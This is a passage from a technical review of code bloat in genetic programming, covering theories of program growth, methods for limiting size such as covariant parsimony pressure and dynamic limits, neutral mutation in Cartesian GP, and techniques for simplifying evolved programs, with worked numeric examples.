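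### Hitchhiking

Tackett's own explanation was that useless code spreads because it sits next to useful code. Researchers already knew this effect from searches on fixed strings, where a bad stretch of characters can take over a population because it happens to adjoin a good one. A small tree in the vocabulary of Tackett's task shows how it would work in programs:

```
(NOP_2 (FOO X Y) 0.7)
```

The program's score comes from (FOO X Y). To pass this code on whole, crossover must cut at FOO or at a node above it. If it cuts at NOP_2, it also copies NOP_2 and the number 0.7. The more deeply useful code is nested in useless code, the more of the possible cuts copy some of the useless code with it, and selection then multiplies both.

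The hitchhiking theory predicts that unused code spreads faster under stronger selection and doesn't spread without selection. Tackett's results fit this prediction, but they fit the other theories too. Hitchhiking also explains the spread of unused code better than it explains growth in program length. A hitchhiker replaces whatever crossover cut out of the receiving program, which may have been just as long. Average length rises only if programs with more unused code also leave more offspring, and hitchhiking alone doesn't explain why they would.

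### Protection from damage

The protection theory offers such a reason. The idea goes back to Andrew Singleton, and McPhee and Miller generalized it in 1995, arguing that a program succeeds in the long run if its offspring behave as it does. Since most crossovers do damage, a program benefits from having code that crossover can change without harm.

Here is a program for x² + x with one such place:

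```
(+ (+ (* x x) x)
   (* 0 (- x 1)))
```

The program has 11 nodes. It multiplies the subtree (- x 1) by zero, so crossover can replace any of that subtree's three nodes without changing the result. A random cut lands there 3 times in 11, or 27% of the time. If the subtree had 101 nodes, the program would have 109, and 93% of cuts would be harmless. The two programs have the same score, but far more of the larger one's children would keep that score.

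If the protection theory is right, programs should grow less when crossover is less destructive. Tackett tested this with brood recombination, which avoids most of the damage by keeping only the best two of ten children. The programs grew no less, so Tackett rejected the theory. The test is weaker than it looks, though, because choosing among ten children also adds selection pressure, which increases growth by Tackett's own measurements. That increase could have offset any reduction from less destructive crossover.

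*Code Growth is Not Caused by Introns* (Luke, 2000) challenges this explanation more directly by examining *inviable code*, which cannot affect the result however much it changes, like the branch under the multiplication by zero. Silva describes the procedure, called marking, in which the computer identifies the inviable regions of each tree and forbids crossover inside them, so a program gains no protection from having them. Inviable code became much rarer, but the trees grew even faster than before. Luke concluded that inviable code is a result of growth and doesn't cause it.

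Those trees still contained another kind of unused code, which Silva calls *unoptimized code*. If the program above ended in (- x x) instead of the multiplication, the branch would still add nothing, but replacing either x with almost anything else would change the result. Unoptimized code therefore offers little protection, yet it accounted for the growth that continued under marking. So Luke's experiment shows that trees can grow without the help of inviable code, but not that they can grow without any unused code. Marking also makes crossover more destructive by forcing it into parts of the program where a change can affect the result. A defender of the protection theory could try to explain the faster growth that way, but would have to identify what provided the protection.

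If protection does drive growth, it should also eventually stop growth. In the example, eight nodes lie outside the idle branch. If the tree had a million nodes and still only those eight outside the branch, a cut would hit one of them 8 times in a million, and a population of 500 would produce about one damaged child every 250 generations. With nearly every program equally fit, the covariance would be close to zero, and size would drift randomly. Runs of 100,000 generations have given some evidence of a limit, though an irregular one. In very long runs, the useful code clusters around the root and becomes highly stable, surrounded by many thousands of useless instructions.

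### Small harmless deletions, large harmless insertions

Protection explains why a program with a large idle branch has more intact children. Soule and Foster proposed removal bias in 1998 to explain why those children also tend to be larger than their parents. A deletion is harmless only if it fits inside the idle branch, while an insertion there is harmless at any size.

The 11-node program shows the effect exactly if it breeds with a copy of itself. Crossover picks one of 11 nodes to cut in each copy, and the branches below those nodes have an average size of 3, so the average insertion is 3 nodes. The harmless cuts, at the three nodes of (- x 1), remove branches of 3, 1 and 1 nodes, an average of only 1.67. To keep the sum simple, count every other cut as damaging:

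| Where crossover cuts | Share of cuts | Average removed | Average inserted | Average child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the idle branch | 3/11 | 1.67 nodes | 3 nodes | 12.33 nodes |
| Anywhere else | 8/11 | 3.5 nodes | 3 nodes | 10.5 nodes |

The average over all children is still 11 nodes, but the intact children are longer. If the damaged ones never become parents, the parents of the next generation average 12.33 nodes.

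Lee Altenberg had earlier suggested a related asymmetry, that a program can gain any amount of code but can't lose more than it has. Crossover would then tend to lengthen programs even without selection. Tackett's results count against this version, since the growth tracked selection pressure and didn't occur without it.

Soule tested removal bias with two modified forms of crossover. The first kept a child only if it was strictly better than its parents, and otherwise put a parent back into the population. This reduced growth to a minimum. The second also kept children that were exactly as good as their parents, and growth was substantial, though still less than under ordinary crossover. Neither form kept children that were worse than their parents, so protection against damage could not explain the difference in growth. Soule concluded that a second cause must work through children with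 unchanged fitness.

Luke objected that the strict version puts back so many parents that it may stall evolution and only delay growth. Silva answered that average fitness in Soule's strict runs still improved faster than under ordinary crossover, so the search had not stalled. The experiment is therefore good evidence that neutral changes matter, but weaker evidence for removal bias, because any theory in which programs lengthen through neutral changes predicts the same result.

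Luke (2003), in *Modification Point Depth and Genome Growth in Genetic Programming*, offers a more general theory that doesn't start from idle branches. The deeper in a tree a change occurs, the less it tends to affect fitness. Large trees have deeper nodes, so a random change to a large tree is more likely to be mild. Deep cuts also remove small branches, so small removals are favoured even if every node does something.

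Tree size strongly affects how much of a tree a random cut removes. In a full binary tree with 7 nodes, a random cut hits one of the top three nodes 43% of the time and removes 35% of the tree on average. With 127 nodes, those figures fall to 2.4% and less than 5%. If children that change little are more likely to keep their parents' fitness, the larger tree has the advantage.

### More long programs than short ones

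Langdon and Poli, in work that began in 1997, looked for the cause in the programs that the search has to choose from. Any behaviour that a short program can produce, a great many longer ones can produce too. Suppose the only building blocks are x, 0 and +, and the task is to return x. The possible solutions are:

| Length in nodes | Programs that return x |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 6 |
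| 7 | 20 |
| 9 | 70 |

The only one-node solution is x, and the two three-node solutions are (+ x 0) and (+ 0 x). Of the 99 solutions with up to nine nodes, 70 have exactly nine. A search that moved among these solutions without favoring any of them would spend most of its time on the longest ones.

In the full version of the theory, selection keeps the search among programs that behave alike. When improvements are hard to find and most changes do harm, the surviving children mainly have the same fitness as their parents, and most programs with that fitness are long. Langdon and Poli called this "fitness causes bloat", and others call it drift. The theory predicts growth in any search that scores variable-length candidates in a fixed way, whether or not they are trees and whether or not the search uses crossover. The growth that appears with mutation alone, and disappears under random selection,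 fits this prediction. Silva reports that Gustafson and colleagues also found that harder problems increase selection pressure and reduce variety in the population, which together lead to bloat.

Soule and Heckendorn (2002) tested protection, removal bias and drift against one another in two experiments, whose results Silva summarises. They first added mutations that change a single node, which can damage a program but don't lengthen it. The programs grew more, as the protection theory predicts, because protection is more useful when damage is more frequent.

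In their other experiment, Soule and Heckendorn compared the size of the branches that crossover removed and inserted with the effect on fitness. Larger removals did more damage, whereas the size of the inserted branch made little difference, which is the asymmetry that removal bias requires. They interpreted their results as support for protection and removal bias and as evidence against drift. If programs grew only because there are more long programs than short ones for the search to find, extra damage from single-node changes should not speed up growth, and removals should not differ so sharply from insertions.

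A supporter of drift could reasonably reply that the theory starts from the fact that most changes do harm, not from a search that wanders freely, so extra mutations should strengthen the preference for children that keep their parents' fitness. The two explanations can also both be true, because the asymmetry between removal and insertion affects how crossover can turn one program into another, while the number of long programs affects which programs the search is likely to reach. The experiments count against drift as a complete explanation of growth in trees, but they don't rule it out as a partial one.

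If all the programs are equally fit, the covariance in the growth equation is zero, and ordinary crossover preserves the average length. So under crossover, an abundance of long programs can't increase the average length by itself. Short programs must also leave fewer offspring than long ones, and protection, removal bias or something like them has to explain why. An operator that tends to produce longer children can increase the average length without this difference in offspring.

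### Crossover makes too many tiny programs

Poli, Dignum and colleagues proposed the newest of the six theories in 2007. Crossover leaves the average length alone, but it spreads the lengths out. If every program in the population is a full binary tree with 7 nodes, one round of crossover gives:

| Length of child | Share of children |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4/49 |
| 3 | 2/49 |
| 5 | 8/49 |
| 7 | 21/49 |
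| 9 | 8/49 |
| 11 | 2/49 |
| 13 | 4/49 |

The one-node children arise when crossover replaces the whole of one parent with a single leaf from the other. Each has a 13-node sibling, so the average is still 7. As crossover repeats, the distribution becomes lopsided, because a program can't have fewer than one node but can have any number above that. A few very long programs then offset many very short ones in the average. The limiting shape is a Lagrange distribution of the second kind.

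Tiny programs can't solve most problems. Suppose programs with one or three nodes score zero and all the others score the same. The remaining children in the table average 7.74 nodes, so the population has grown by 0.74 nodes in one generation, even though no program in this calculation contains unused code. Crossover then makes more tiny programs, selection discards them, and the average size rises again.

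This order of events agrees with Luke's view that unused code follows from growth. The search favours longer programs because the shortest ones fail, and once programs are longer than the task requires, the extra code does little. The theory does not predict which nodes will be idle.

Several of the theory's predictions have held up in the experiments that Silva reviews. Populations that started close to the lopsided distribution bloated more readily than those created in the usual ways. Smaller populations bloated more slowly, and so did those in which the search copied its best programs unchanged into the next generation. A cap on size can even speed up growth early in a run by encouraging small programs. The pull towards small programs is strongest when the average size is low, so the theory seems to explain how growth starts better than why it continues in populations of very large trees.

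### Which causes can act together

A single crossover can involve several of these causes. When two copies of the 11-node program were crossed, the idle branch kept some of the children intact (protection), and those children were longer than the damaged ones (removal bias). Some of the damaged children had only one node (crossover bias). Hitchhiking could have brought the idle branch into the program. Because long programs with the same behaviour are so plentiful, the search doesn't run out of larger versions to move to. We don't know how much each cause contributes, and the answer probably varies with the representation and the operators.

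Crossover bias and modification depth are theories about trees, and the evidence for removal bias also comes from trees. A list of register instructions has no root, and a line whose result is never read can change without affecting the output, so unused code has more scope to protect a program from harmful changes. Even there, Silva reports that Brameier and Banzhaf found crossover with no effect on fitness to be the main cause of growth, ahead of destructive crossover. Where the representation fixes the total size, as in Thompson's circuits or Cartesian genetic programming, any benefit from robustness has to appear as fewer parts in use, which Thompson suspected had happened in his circuit.

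Whether idle code protects useful code also depends on how the number of changes is set. Ordinary crossover makes one cut per program, so idle code makes that cut less likely to land in useful code. If mutation instead gives every node its own 1% chance of changing, idle code offers no protection. The eight nodes that matter in the example all stay the same 92% of the time, whether the idle branch has three nodes or three thousand.

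Crossover bias almost disappears when a language model writes the changes. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve do not swap random branches, so they do not produce a steady supply of one-node programs. The reason for removal bias also disappears, because a model that recognises a useless block can delete all of it in one edit. A similar bias may remain if models are more cautious about deleting code than adding it, which is plausible because an addition is less likely to break working code.

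The case for protection is weaker as well, since a model doesn't pick edit locations at random. Hitchhiking carries over most easily. When AlphaEvolve edits one passage of a high-scoring file, the rest of the file passes to the child unchanged, including any unused code. FunSearch has more opportunity to drop such code because its model rewrites the whole function. Long programs still outnumber short ones with the same behaviour, but a model trained on human code doesn't sample them evenly.

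When a language model writes the edits, the growth equation must again include the average change in length from parent to child. Subtree crossover preserves average length, but a language model may not. If its edits added three lines on average, the population would grow by three lines per generation even with parents chosen at random. Tackett's comparison with random selection would separate this growth from growth caused by selection. One of the baselines that Gideoni and colleagues ran comes close to that comparison, since it gave the model earlier working programs regardless of their scores. Steady growth in those programs would point to the model's tendency to lengthen code, or to the requirement that a program run at all.

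## Limiting growth during the search

A search can control program size with caps, which apply when a new program is about to enter the population, or with penalties and tournaments, which apply when the search picks parents. Any of these methods can also stop the search from finding a solution, so the choice depends partly on how much unused code the search can handle.

### Fixed and moving caps

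Koza's standard cap for programs made by crossover was 17 levels. Traditionally, if crossover produces a child that is too deep, one of its parents goes into the next generation instead. A full binary tree with 17 levels has 131,071 nodes, so a cap like this protects the computer's memory but doesn't limit bloat until the programs are huge.

The replacement rule also copies large parents more often than small ones, because large parents produce most of the oversized children. The population then fills up with programs close to the limit. A depth cap tends to give bushy trees in which most branches run to full depth, while a cap on the number of nodes tends to give long, thin ones. The search can avoid this copying by retrying the crossover, or by admitting the oversized child with a score of zero so that it never becomes a parent. Silva leans towards the zero score, because every retry is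 another chance to make one of the tiny, unfit programs that cause growth according to the crossover bias theory.

A rule of thumb is to set the cap 50% to 200% above the estimated size of the smallest program that could solve the task. For the thirteen-node ant solution, that gives roughly 20 to 39 nodes. The smallest size is usually unknown before the search, so the estimate may be too low. If the cap is below the smallest solution, the run cannot succeed, and its failure looks the same as failure on a hard problem.

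Silva's *dynamic limits* avoid most of this guesswork. The limit starts low, at the depth of the deepest tree in the first generation. The search rejects any child deeper than the limit, unless the child scores better than every program found so far. In that case, the limit rises to the child's depth. One variant also lets the limit fall again, and another limits the number of nodes instead of the depth.

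In early tests on a formula-fitting task and a three-input parity task, Silva started the limit at 6 or 9 levels. Starting at 6 gave smaller trees without making the search worse at finding good solutions. The search also produces a series of programs, each longer and more accurate than the last, so a user can pick one short enough to understand.

Silva then tested the method on four standard problems: fitting a quartic polynomial, the Santa Fe ant trail, five-input parity and an 11-input multiplexer (a circuit in which three address inputs select one of eight data inputs). The versions that limited depth scored about as well as the baseline with significantly smaller trees, but those that limited the number of nodes did less well. Silva also tried capping the total number of nodes in the whole population, which shrinks the population when its programs get long. This cap worked exceptionally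 well on the polynomial, but dynamic limits were better across the four problems.

### A penalty that cancels expected growth

The simplest way to make selection take account of length is to subtract a penalty from the score:

penalised fitness = fitness − c × length

The penalty per node, c, must be large enough to prevent bloat but not so large that the search mostly rewards shortness. The right value also changes during a run, so a constant that works at the start can harm the search later, when the programs differ little in score but a lot in length.

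Poli and McPhee (2008), in *Covariant Parsimony Pressure for Genetic Programming*, derived a value for c from the growth equation of the previous section, which makes expected growth proportional to the covariance of length and fitness. With the penalty in place, that covariance becomes

Cov(length, fitness − c × length) = Cov(length, fitness) − c × Var(length)

where Var(length) is the variance of the lengths. Setting this to zero gives

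c = Cov(length, fitness) / Var(length)

In the earlier population of four programs, the covariance was 8.75. The lengths 5, 10, 15 and 20 have a variance of 31.25, so c = 8.75 / 31.25 = 0.28.

| Length | Fitness | Penalty | Penalised fitness | Chance of being chosen as a parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 30% |
| 10 | 3 | 2.8 | 0.2 | 10% |
| 15 | 5 | 4.2 | 0.8 | 40% |
| 20 | 6 | 5.6 | 0.4 | 20% |

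The expected length of a parent is now 12.5 nodes, the same as the current mean. Without the penalty it was 14.7.

This c is also the slope of the straight line that best fits fitness against length. With the penalty, a program's score therefore depends on how its fitness compares with what is typical for its length. The 15-node program does best because it lies furthest above the line, and the 10-node program does worst because it lies furthest below.

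The search has to recalculate c in every generation, since the covariance and the variance both change. It also needs to keep the original scores, because those show whether a program has solved the task. If every program has the same length, the variance is zero and the formula divides by zero, so an implementation should set c to zero. If longer programs tend to be less fit, c is negative and rewards length. A user who is happy for programs to shrink can keep c from going below zero.

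Holding the average at its starting value is a bad idea if the first programs are too small for the task. Poli and McPhee's method can also steer the average to a chosen target. If d is the desired change in mean length, the same algebra gives

c = [Cov(length, fitness) − d × mean fitness] / [Var(length) − d × mean length]

In 500-generation demonstrations on a six-input multiplexer, one target stayed at 150 nodes, another rose by one node per generation, and a third oscillated between about 100 and 200. Other runs left program size uncontrolled until the average reached 250 nodes, then held it there. This is probably the most practical method for someone who doesn't know how large a solution has to be.

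The target formula also covers searches in which the changes themselves tend to lengthen programs, as a language model's edits may. If each edit adds half a node on average, setting d to −0.5 offsets that growth. In the example, this means raising c from 0.28 to about 0.287. The formula is exact only if a program's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its penalised fitness. It is at best an approximation with tournaments or with the sampling rules of FunSearch and AlphaEvolve.

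### When the penalty is too strong

The step from 0.28 to 0.287 is tiny, which is a warning in itself. Here is the same population under a range of penalties:

| c | Penalised fitness (lengths 5, 10, 15, 20) | Expected length of a parent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 3, 5, 6 | 14.7 |
| 0.20 | 1, 1, 2, 2 | 14.2 |
| 0.28 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.8, 0.4 | 12.5 |
| 0.30 | 0.5, 0, 0.5, 0 | 10.0 |
| 0.40 | 0, −1, −1, −2 | Undefined, since no value is positive |

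At 0.30 the fittest program can no longer become a parent. At 0.40, ranking programs by penalised fitness would put the least fit first and the fittest last. If that continues, the population collapses to tiny programs that are useless for the task. Once only one-node programs remain, crossover can't restore larger ones, because exchanging parts between two of them gives two more one-node programs.

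A collapse is easy to see in a run's logs if they record program length and the original score as well as the penalised fitness. Average length drops steeply over a few generations and its variance approaches zero. The best penalised fitness may hold steady or even improve while the best original score falls, so someone who plots only the penalised fitness could mistake the collapse for progress.

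An average over many runs can hide the benefit of a length penalty. In *Effects of Code Growth and Parsimony Pressure on Populations in Genetic Programming*, Soule and Foster (1998) investigated why length penalties often seemed to make search worse. They traced the poor averages to "failed" populations, which outweighed the populations where the penalty had worked. If a penalty lowers the average score over, for example, fifty runs, it is worth checking the individual runs before abandoning the penalty. A weaker penalty is the right response if ten runs collapsed and forty did well, but fifty mediocre runs suggest some other problem.

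### Tournaments that compare size

Tournaments can take size into account without a penalty per node. In the mildest version, *lexicographic parsimony pressure*, the program with the better score wins, and size only breaks ties. This method has no parameter to set, but it affects selection only when scores tie. Ties are common in the ant problem, where the score is a whole number from 0 to 89, but two of Thompson's circuits would hardly ever have tied exactly, because their score was a voltage difference.

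*Double tournament* applies size pressure even when scores differ. The search first holds ordinary tournaments on score, then a second tournament on size among the winners (or the other way round). In the population of four, if each score tournament has two entrants drawn with replacement, the winners average 15.6 nodes. If two of these winners then compete on size and the smaller always wins, the average falls to 13.2. If the smaller wins only 70% of the time, the average is 14.6. The pressure is gentle because programs reach the size round only by winning on score.

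Other methods limit size more crudely. A *proportional tournament* decides a set share of contests on size alone. The *Tarpeian method* gives the worst possible score to a random selection of longer-than-average programs without running them. This saves evaluation time but may discard a long program that would have been the best of the run. Silva reports that treating size and score as two separate objectives has given inconsistent results.

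Luke and Panait compared nine such methods in 2006, adding each one to a standard depth cap and testing it on the same four problems Silva used. A cap combined with pressure on size generally worked better than either alone. Silva interprets the comparison as showing that double tournament is one of the best methods available and that the Tarpeian method couldn't beat several others, older and newer. Silva later tested dynamic limits against a plain linear penalty and double tournament. The dynamic limits matched some of the best existing methods and had no parameter to tune. Methods that vary the population size did poorly.

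All of this evidence comes from four small problems on trees, so it doesn't establish a ranking for anything else. Still, a depth cap with a modest preference for smaller programs is a sensible default and easy to set up. *Parsimony Pressure*, a documentation page for the Python evolutionary search library LEAP, describes how to apply such a preference by penalizing length or by breaking ties by size.

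### Steering the whole distribution of lengths

*Operator equalisation* came out of the crossover bias theory, and it controls how many programs of each length the search accepts.

The search sorts programs into bins by length, say 1–10 nodes, 11–20 and so on, and gives each bin a quota. A child normally enters the next generation only if its bin has room. In a version by Silva and Dignum, each bin's quota is proportional to its average fitness. If three bins average 2, 3 and 5, a population of 500 is split into 100, 150 and 250 places. A full bin still accepts a child that is fitter than every program in it, and a new bin can be opened for a child whose length has none if it is the best program of the run so far. Tiny programs and long ones therefore get few places unless they score well.

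Silva and Vanneschi tested this version in 2009, along with a newer one that makes small changes to a rejected child until it fits the nearest open bin. The task was to predict oral bioavailability, the share of a drug taken by mouth that reaches the bloodstream. Programs did not bloat under either version. They were smaller than those from ordinary genetic programming and predicted new cases no worse.

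The main drawback of operator equalisation is wasted work. Its first version has to run a child before it can tell whether the child is good enough to enter a full bin, so it may run and reject a great many programs to fill one generation. Comparing it with a simple cap by number of generations leaves out those rejected programs, so the number of programs run, or the time taken, is a fairer measure.

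### Why some unused code may be worth keeping

Unused code slows the search. *On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming* (2024) points out that it makes a program harder to damage but also harder to improve. In the previous section's 109-node example, 93% of crossover cuts fell in the idle branch and could not change what the program did, so most of the computing time would have gone to scoring the same behaviour again.

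But removing unused code as fast as it appears can also stop a search, and there is a proof of this for some artificial problems. In one of them, MAJORITY, the leaves of a tree carry variables x₁ to xₙ or their negations, and the other nodes only join branches. A variable counts towards the score if it appears at least once and at least as often as its negation.

*Bounding Bloat in Genetic Programming* (2018) analysed a minimal search on MAJORITY and a similar problem. The search holds one program, changes it at random, and keeps the new version unless it scores worse. Even with no preference for small trees, the search stayed efficient and the trees became only moderately larger than necessary. Getting a small final tree still required some control of size. The analysis also suggests making deletions more likely than insertions, which would control size without changing selection.

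Kötzing, Lagodzinski and colleagues (2018), in *Destructiveness of Lexicographic Parsimony Pressure and Alleviation by a Concatenation Crossover*, then changed the rule so that a variable counts only if it outnumbers its negation by at least c. Take c = 2, and suppose that x₇ doesn't appear in the tree at all:

1. A mutation adds one leaf carrying x₇. The score stays the same, so the leaf is unused code.
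2. A search that breaks ties by size rejects the new tree, because it is longer and no better.
3. The second x₇ leaf, which would have raised the score, never gets a first leaf to join.

This search can get stuck forever. Letting it add several leaves in one mutation barely helps, because all of them would have to be right. Without tie-breaking, the first leaf can stay in the program until the second is added, and the search solved the problem efficiently in experiments.

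Kötzing and colleagues also built a problem where, conversely, the search with tie-breaking is efficient and the search without it fails because of bloat. In this problem, a variable counts only if at least two-thirds of its leaves are positive, and each further positive leaf adds a smaller bonus. One positive leaf is worth 1.5, two 1.75 and three 1.875.

A form of crossover solved both problems with the size control left on. It joins two whole trees under a new node and then prunes the result by local search, so a tree that lacks x₇ can receive both leaves at once from a partner. Kötzing and colleagues call this crossover far from practical use. Plausibly, though, strict size control also does less harm in other searches if they can make a large useful change in one step, as a language model can when it rewrites a function. FunSearch's preference for shorter programs among those with equal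 scores is also milder than strict tie-breaking, since longer programs stay in the database and can still be sampled.

### Neutral mutations in Cartesian genetic programming

Cartesian genetic programming is the form of evolutionary search in which researchers have argued most about this. Silva lists it among the methods that don't seem to bloat at all. Its graphs have a fixed size, and nodes that don't feed the output are *inactive*. In this small example, node 0 is the input x and node 1 is the constant 1:

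```
node 2 = node 0 * node 0      (x * x)
node 3 = node 0 + node 1      (inactive)
node 4 = node 2 + node 0      (x * x + x)
output = node 4
```

The usual search keeps one parent and makes four mutated copies in each generation. A copy replaces the parent if it scores at least as well, so neutral mutations can accumulate. Three such mutations could turn node 3 into node 2 * node 0, which is x³, without affecting the output. One more mutation, connecting node 4 to node 3 instead of node 0, then changes the program from x² + x to x² + x³. Inactive nodes take almost no time, because the computer can work back from the output to find the active nodes and run only those.

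Yu and Miller (2001) measured neutral change directly on a Boolean benchmark and found that searches did better when they allowed more of it. Miller and Smith (2006) varied the size of the graph and the mutation rate, and found that the search worked best with extremely large graphs in which over 95% of the genes (the numbers that specify the nodes) were inactive. Neutral mutations may not explain all of this gain, because a larger graph also changes other things, such as how many nodes a new connection can link to.

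Collins's 2005 objection concerns a 2002 follow-up by Yu and Miller, which included the parity problem with only two functions, XOR (true when its inputs differ) and EQ (true when they agree). Any program built from these two computes the parity of some subset of the inputs, possibly inverted. The parities of two different subsets agree on exactly half of the test cases, so every wrong program gets half of the cases right, or none if it is the exact inverse of the solution. Since these scores don't show which wrong programs are closer to a solution, the search can only move at random until it finds one.

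Collins compared Cartesian genetic programming with random guessing and found that it reached solutions less often than their share among all formulas would predict. Collins attributed this to the representation, whose room for inactive nodes biases which formulas the search visits. A simple random sampler that built formulas with no unused parts did considerably better than Cartesian genetic programming.

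This result shows that neutrality was a handicap on this version of parity. It also shows that a rising success rate doesn't prove that neutral mutations help unless random sampling does worse. It doesn't refute the 2001 or 2006 results, which concern different experiments, and it is little guide to tasks where a partly correct program earns partial credit. Kötzing and colleagues' proofs are about trees, but they make a general answer unlikely, since the search had to accept neutral growth to succeed on one of their problems and failed on another when it did so.

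An inactive node can be useful during the search because a later mutation may connect it. That benefit ends with the search, so it is no reason to leave unused code in the final program. Someone who may want to resume the search can save the whole population unchanged and strip only the copy that people will read or run.

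## Stripping an evolved program to the parts that matter

Someone who wants to understand an evolved program should first make it shorter. Javed, Gobet and Lane, in *Simplification of genetic programs*, a survey of the methods, treat explanation as the main purpose of simplifying and control of bloat as a possible extra benefit. The work goes in this order:

1. Trace back from the output and delete every instruction that has no path to it.
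2. Simplify the rest with the rules of algebra.
3. Knock out the remaining parts and delete those that make no difference.
4. Test the reduced program against the original.

The quick and certain steps come first. Tracing takes one pass through the code and needs no test data. Algebra is also exact, as long as its rules hold for the arithmetic the program uses. Knock-out tests can remove code the first two steps leave behind, but they are only as reliable as the test data. Deleting something in step 2 or 3 can cut the last link between an earlier instruction and the output, so it is worth running the trace again afterwards.

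No procedure can find every unused part of every program. Such a procedure would have to decide whether any two programs behave the same way, which is impossible in general.

### Tracing back from the output

This program receives its input in r0 and leaves its output there:

```
1:  r1 = r0 + r0
2:  r2 = r0 * 3
3:  r1 = r1 - r0
4:  r3 = r2 + r1
5:  r0 = r1 * r1
```

Brameier and Banzhaf's backward pass keeps a list of the registers whose values can still affect the output. It starts at the end of the program with only r0 on the list and moves up one line at a time. If a line writes to a register that isn't on the list, the line is structurally unused. If the register is on the list, the pass keeps the line, removes that register from the list, and then adds the registers that the line reads.

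| Line | Needed after this line | Writes to | Result | Needed before this line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | r0 | r0 | Keep | r1 |
| 4 | r1 | r3 | Drop | r1 |
| 3 | r1 | r1 | Keep | r0, r1 |
| 2 | r0, r1 | r2 | Drop | r0, r1 |
| 1 | r0, r1 | r1 | Keep | r0 |

Working backwards removes lines 2 and 4 in one pass. A simpler check that looks for results no other line reads would find only line 4 at first, because line 4 reads the result of line 2.

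Real programs need a few additions to the rule:

- **Conditions.** If a line runs only when some condition holds, the register's old value may survive, so the register stays on the list. The registers that the condition reads join it.
- **Actions.** ADVANCE moves the ant even though no instruction reads a result from it, so the trace has to treat every such action as an output.
- **Stored values.** Some programs keep a variable for the next time they run. That variable counts as an output unless the next run overwrites it before using it.
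- **Random numbers.** *AutoML-Zero* (2020), which evolved machine-learning algorithms as lists of instructions, gives an example where static analysis deleted a line that filled a variable with random numbers. If every random draw comes from one stream, deleting such a line shifts all the later draws. The score can then change for a fixed random seed, although the program is no better or worse.

On a physical chip, a trace can miss parts that matter, as it missed the grey cells in Thompson's tone discriminator.

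### Simplifying the rest

Three lines of the example remain. Line 1 doubles the input and line 3 subtracts the input again, so r1 holds the original input when line 5 squares it. The whole program is

```
r0 = r0 * r0
```

Neither line 1 nor line 3 was structurally unused. Together they were a roundabout way to copy a number.

A computer that applies rewriting rules one after another can miss a simplification that a person sees at once. For example, if x is the input, the rule (a + b) − b = a turns (x + x) − x into x. But if the computer first applies another correct rule and replaces x + x with 2 × x, it gets 2 × x − x, and the first rule no longer matches. An ordinary simplifier discards the old form at each step, so its result can depend on the order of the rules.

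*Equality saturation* avoids this by keeping all the forms. It stores them in an *e-graph*, a structure that puts expressions known to be equal into one group and lets each operation take whole groups as its inputs. On the example it works like this:

1. The e-graph starts with the original expression, ((x + x) − x) × ((x + x) − x).
2. One rule adds 2 × x to the group that contains x + x. Both forms stay.
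3. The rule (a + b) − b = a still matches, because x + x is still there. The group for (x + x) − x therefore merges with the group for x.
4. The multiplication takes groups as inputs, so x × x is now one of the forms of the whole program.
5. When the rules add nothing new, or at a set limit, the computer picks the smallest form.

The last step needs a definition of "smallest". *The Inefficiency of Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression* (2024) picks the form with the fewest adjustable constants, breaks ties by choosing the one with the fewest nodes, and settles any remaining ties by a fixed ordering.

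Researchers have used the method on evolved programs most directly in symbolic regression, the search for a formula that fits a set of data. These formulas contain constants that a separate procedure tunes to the data, and evolution often puts in more constants than a formula needs. For example, p₁ × (p₂ × x + p₃) multiplies out to p₁p₂ × x + p₁p₃. Each product is just another constant, so p₄ × x + p₅ can express the same lines with two constants instead of three. The extra constant makes the formula harder to read. Kronberger and Olivetti de França (2025), in *Effects of reducing redundant parameters in parameter optimization for symbolic regression*, point out that it also makes tuning harder, because many combinations of values then fit equally well.

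Olivetti de França and Kronberger (2023), in *Reducing Overparameterization of Symbolic Regression Models with Equality Saturation*, found that equality saturation very often reached the minimum number of constants, and did so more consistently than SymPy, a widely used Python algebra library. According to *Equality Graph Assisted Symbolic Regression* (2025), SymPy sometimes increased the number of constants. That can happen when a simplifier turns 2.5 × (x + y) into 2.5 × x + 2.5 × y, because a tuning procedure may treat the two copies of 2.5 as separate constants.

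The technique also measures how much a search repeats itself. *Improving Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression with Equality Graphs* (2025) cites a count, made with equality saturation, in which only around 40% of the expressions that genetic programming visited were unique. The rest repeated a formula already tried, sometimes in a different form. *EGG-SR* builds e-graphs into the search itself, including searches that use language models.

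Simplifying an evolved program with algebraic rules can change its output. Many genetic programming systems make division by zero return a fixed number so that programs don't crash. Replacing x / x with 1 is then correct at x = 0 only if that number is 1. Rounding can also make a simplification wrong. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (x + 10¹⁶) − 10¹⁶ rounds to 0 when x is 1, so simplifying it to x changes the answer to 1. An evolved program may depend on such quirks, because the search scored the results the computer calculated.

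### Knocking out one part at a time

The experimenter then runs a knock-out test on each remaining part. After static analysis, *AutoML-Zero* used knock-outs, which it called ablation studies, to find more instructions to remove.

The way an experimenter disables a part can affect whether it appears necessary. In the five-line program, suppose r1 starts at 0 and the experimenter deletes line 1. Line 3 then gives −x instead of x, and line 5 squares it, so the output is still x². If r1 starts at 1, the output becomes (1 − x)², and line 1 looks essential. Trying two or three replacement values helps guard against misleading results like these.

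In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues knocked out each instruction in 23 evolved programs. The programs came from Avida, a software platform in which programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for processing time. A program earned extra time by performing any of nine logic functions on 32-bit strings. The hardest, EQU, outputs a 1 wherever two strings agree. The only logic instruction available was NAND, which outputs 0 when both inputs are 1 and outputs 1 otherwise. EQU takes at least five NANDs. Every population started from a 50-instruction program that could only copy itself. Fifteen instructions did the copying, and the other 35 were blanks.

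EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. In each of the 23, Lenski and colleagues took the first program on the line of descent that could perform EQU. They replaced each of its instructions in turn with one that does nothing, leaving the others in place, and recorded which functions the program could still perform.

The program they describe in most detail had 60 instructions, and removing any one of 35 of them made EQU fail. Of those 35, 22 were also necessary for simpler functions and 3 for copying. The other 25 instructions were not all unused, because an instruction can matter for copying or another function without mattering for EQU. The results therefore form a grid with a row for each instruction and a column for each function, a format that suits knockout tests on any program with several functions.

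Across all 23 programs, EQU needed 17 to 43 instructions, with a median of 28. The full programs had 49 to 356 instructions.

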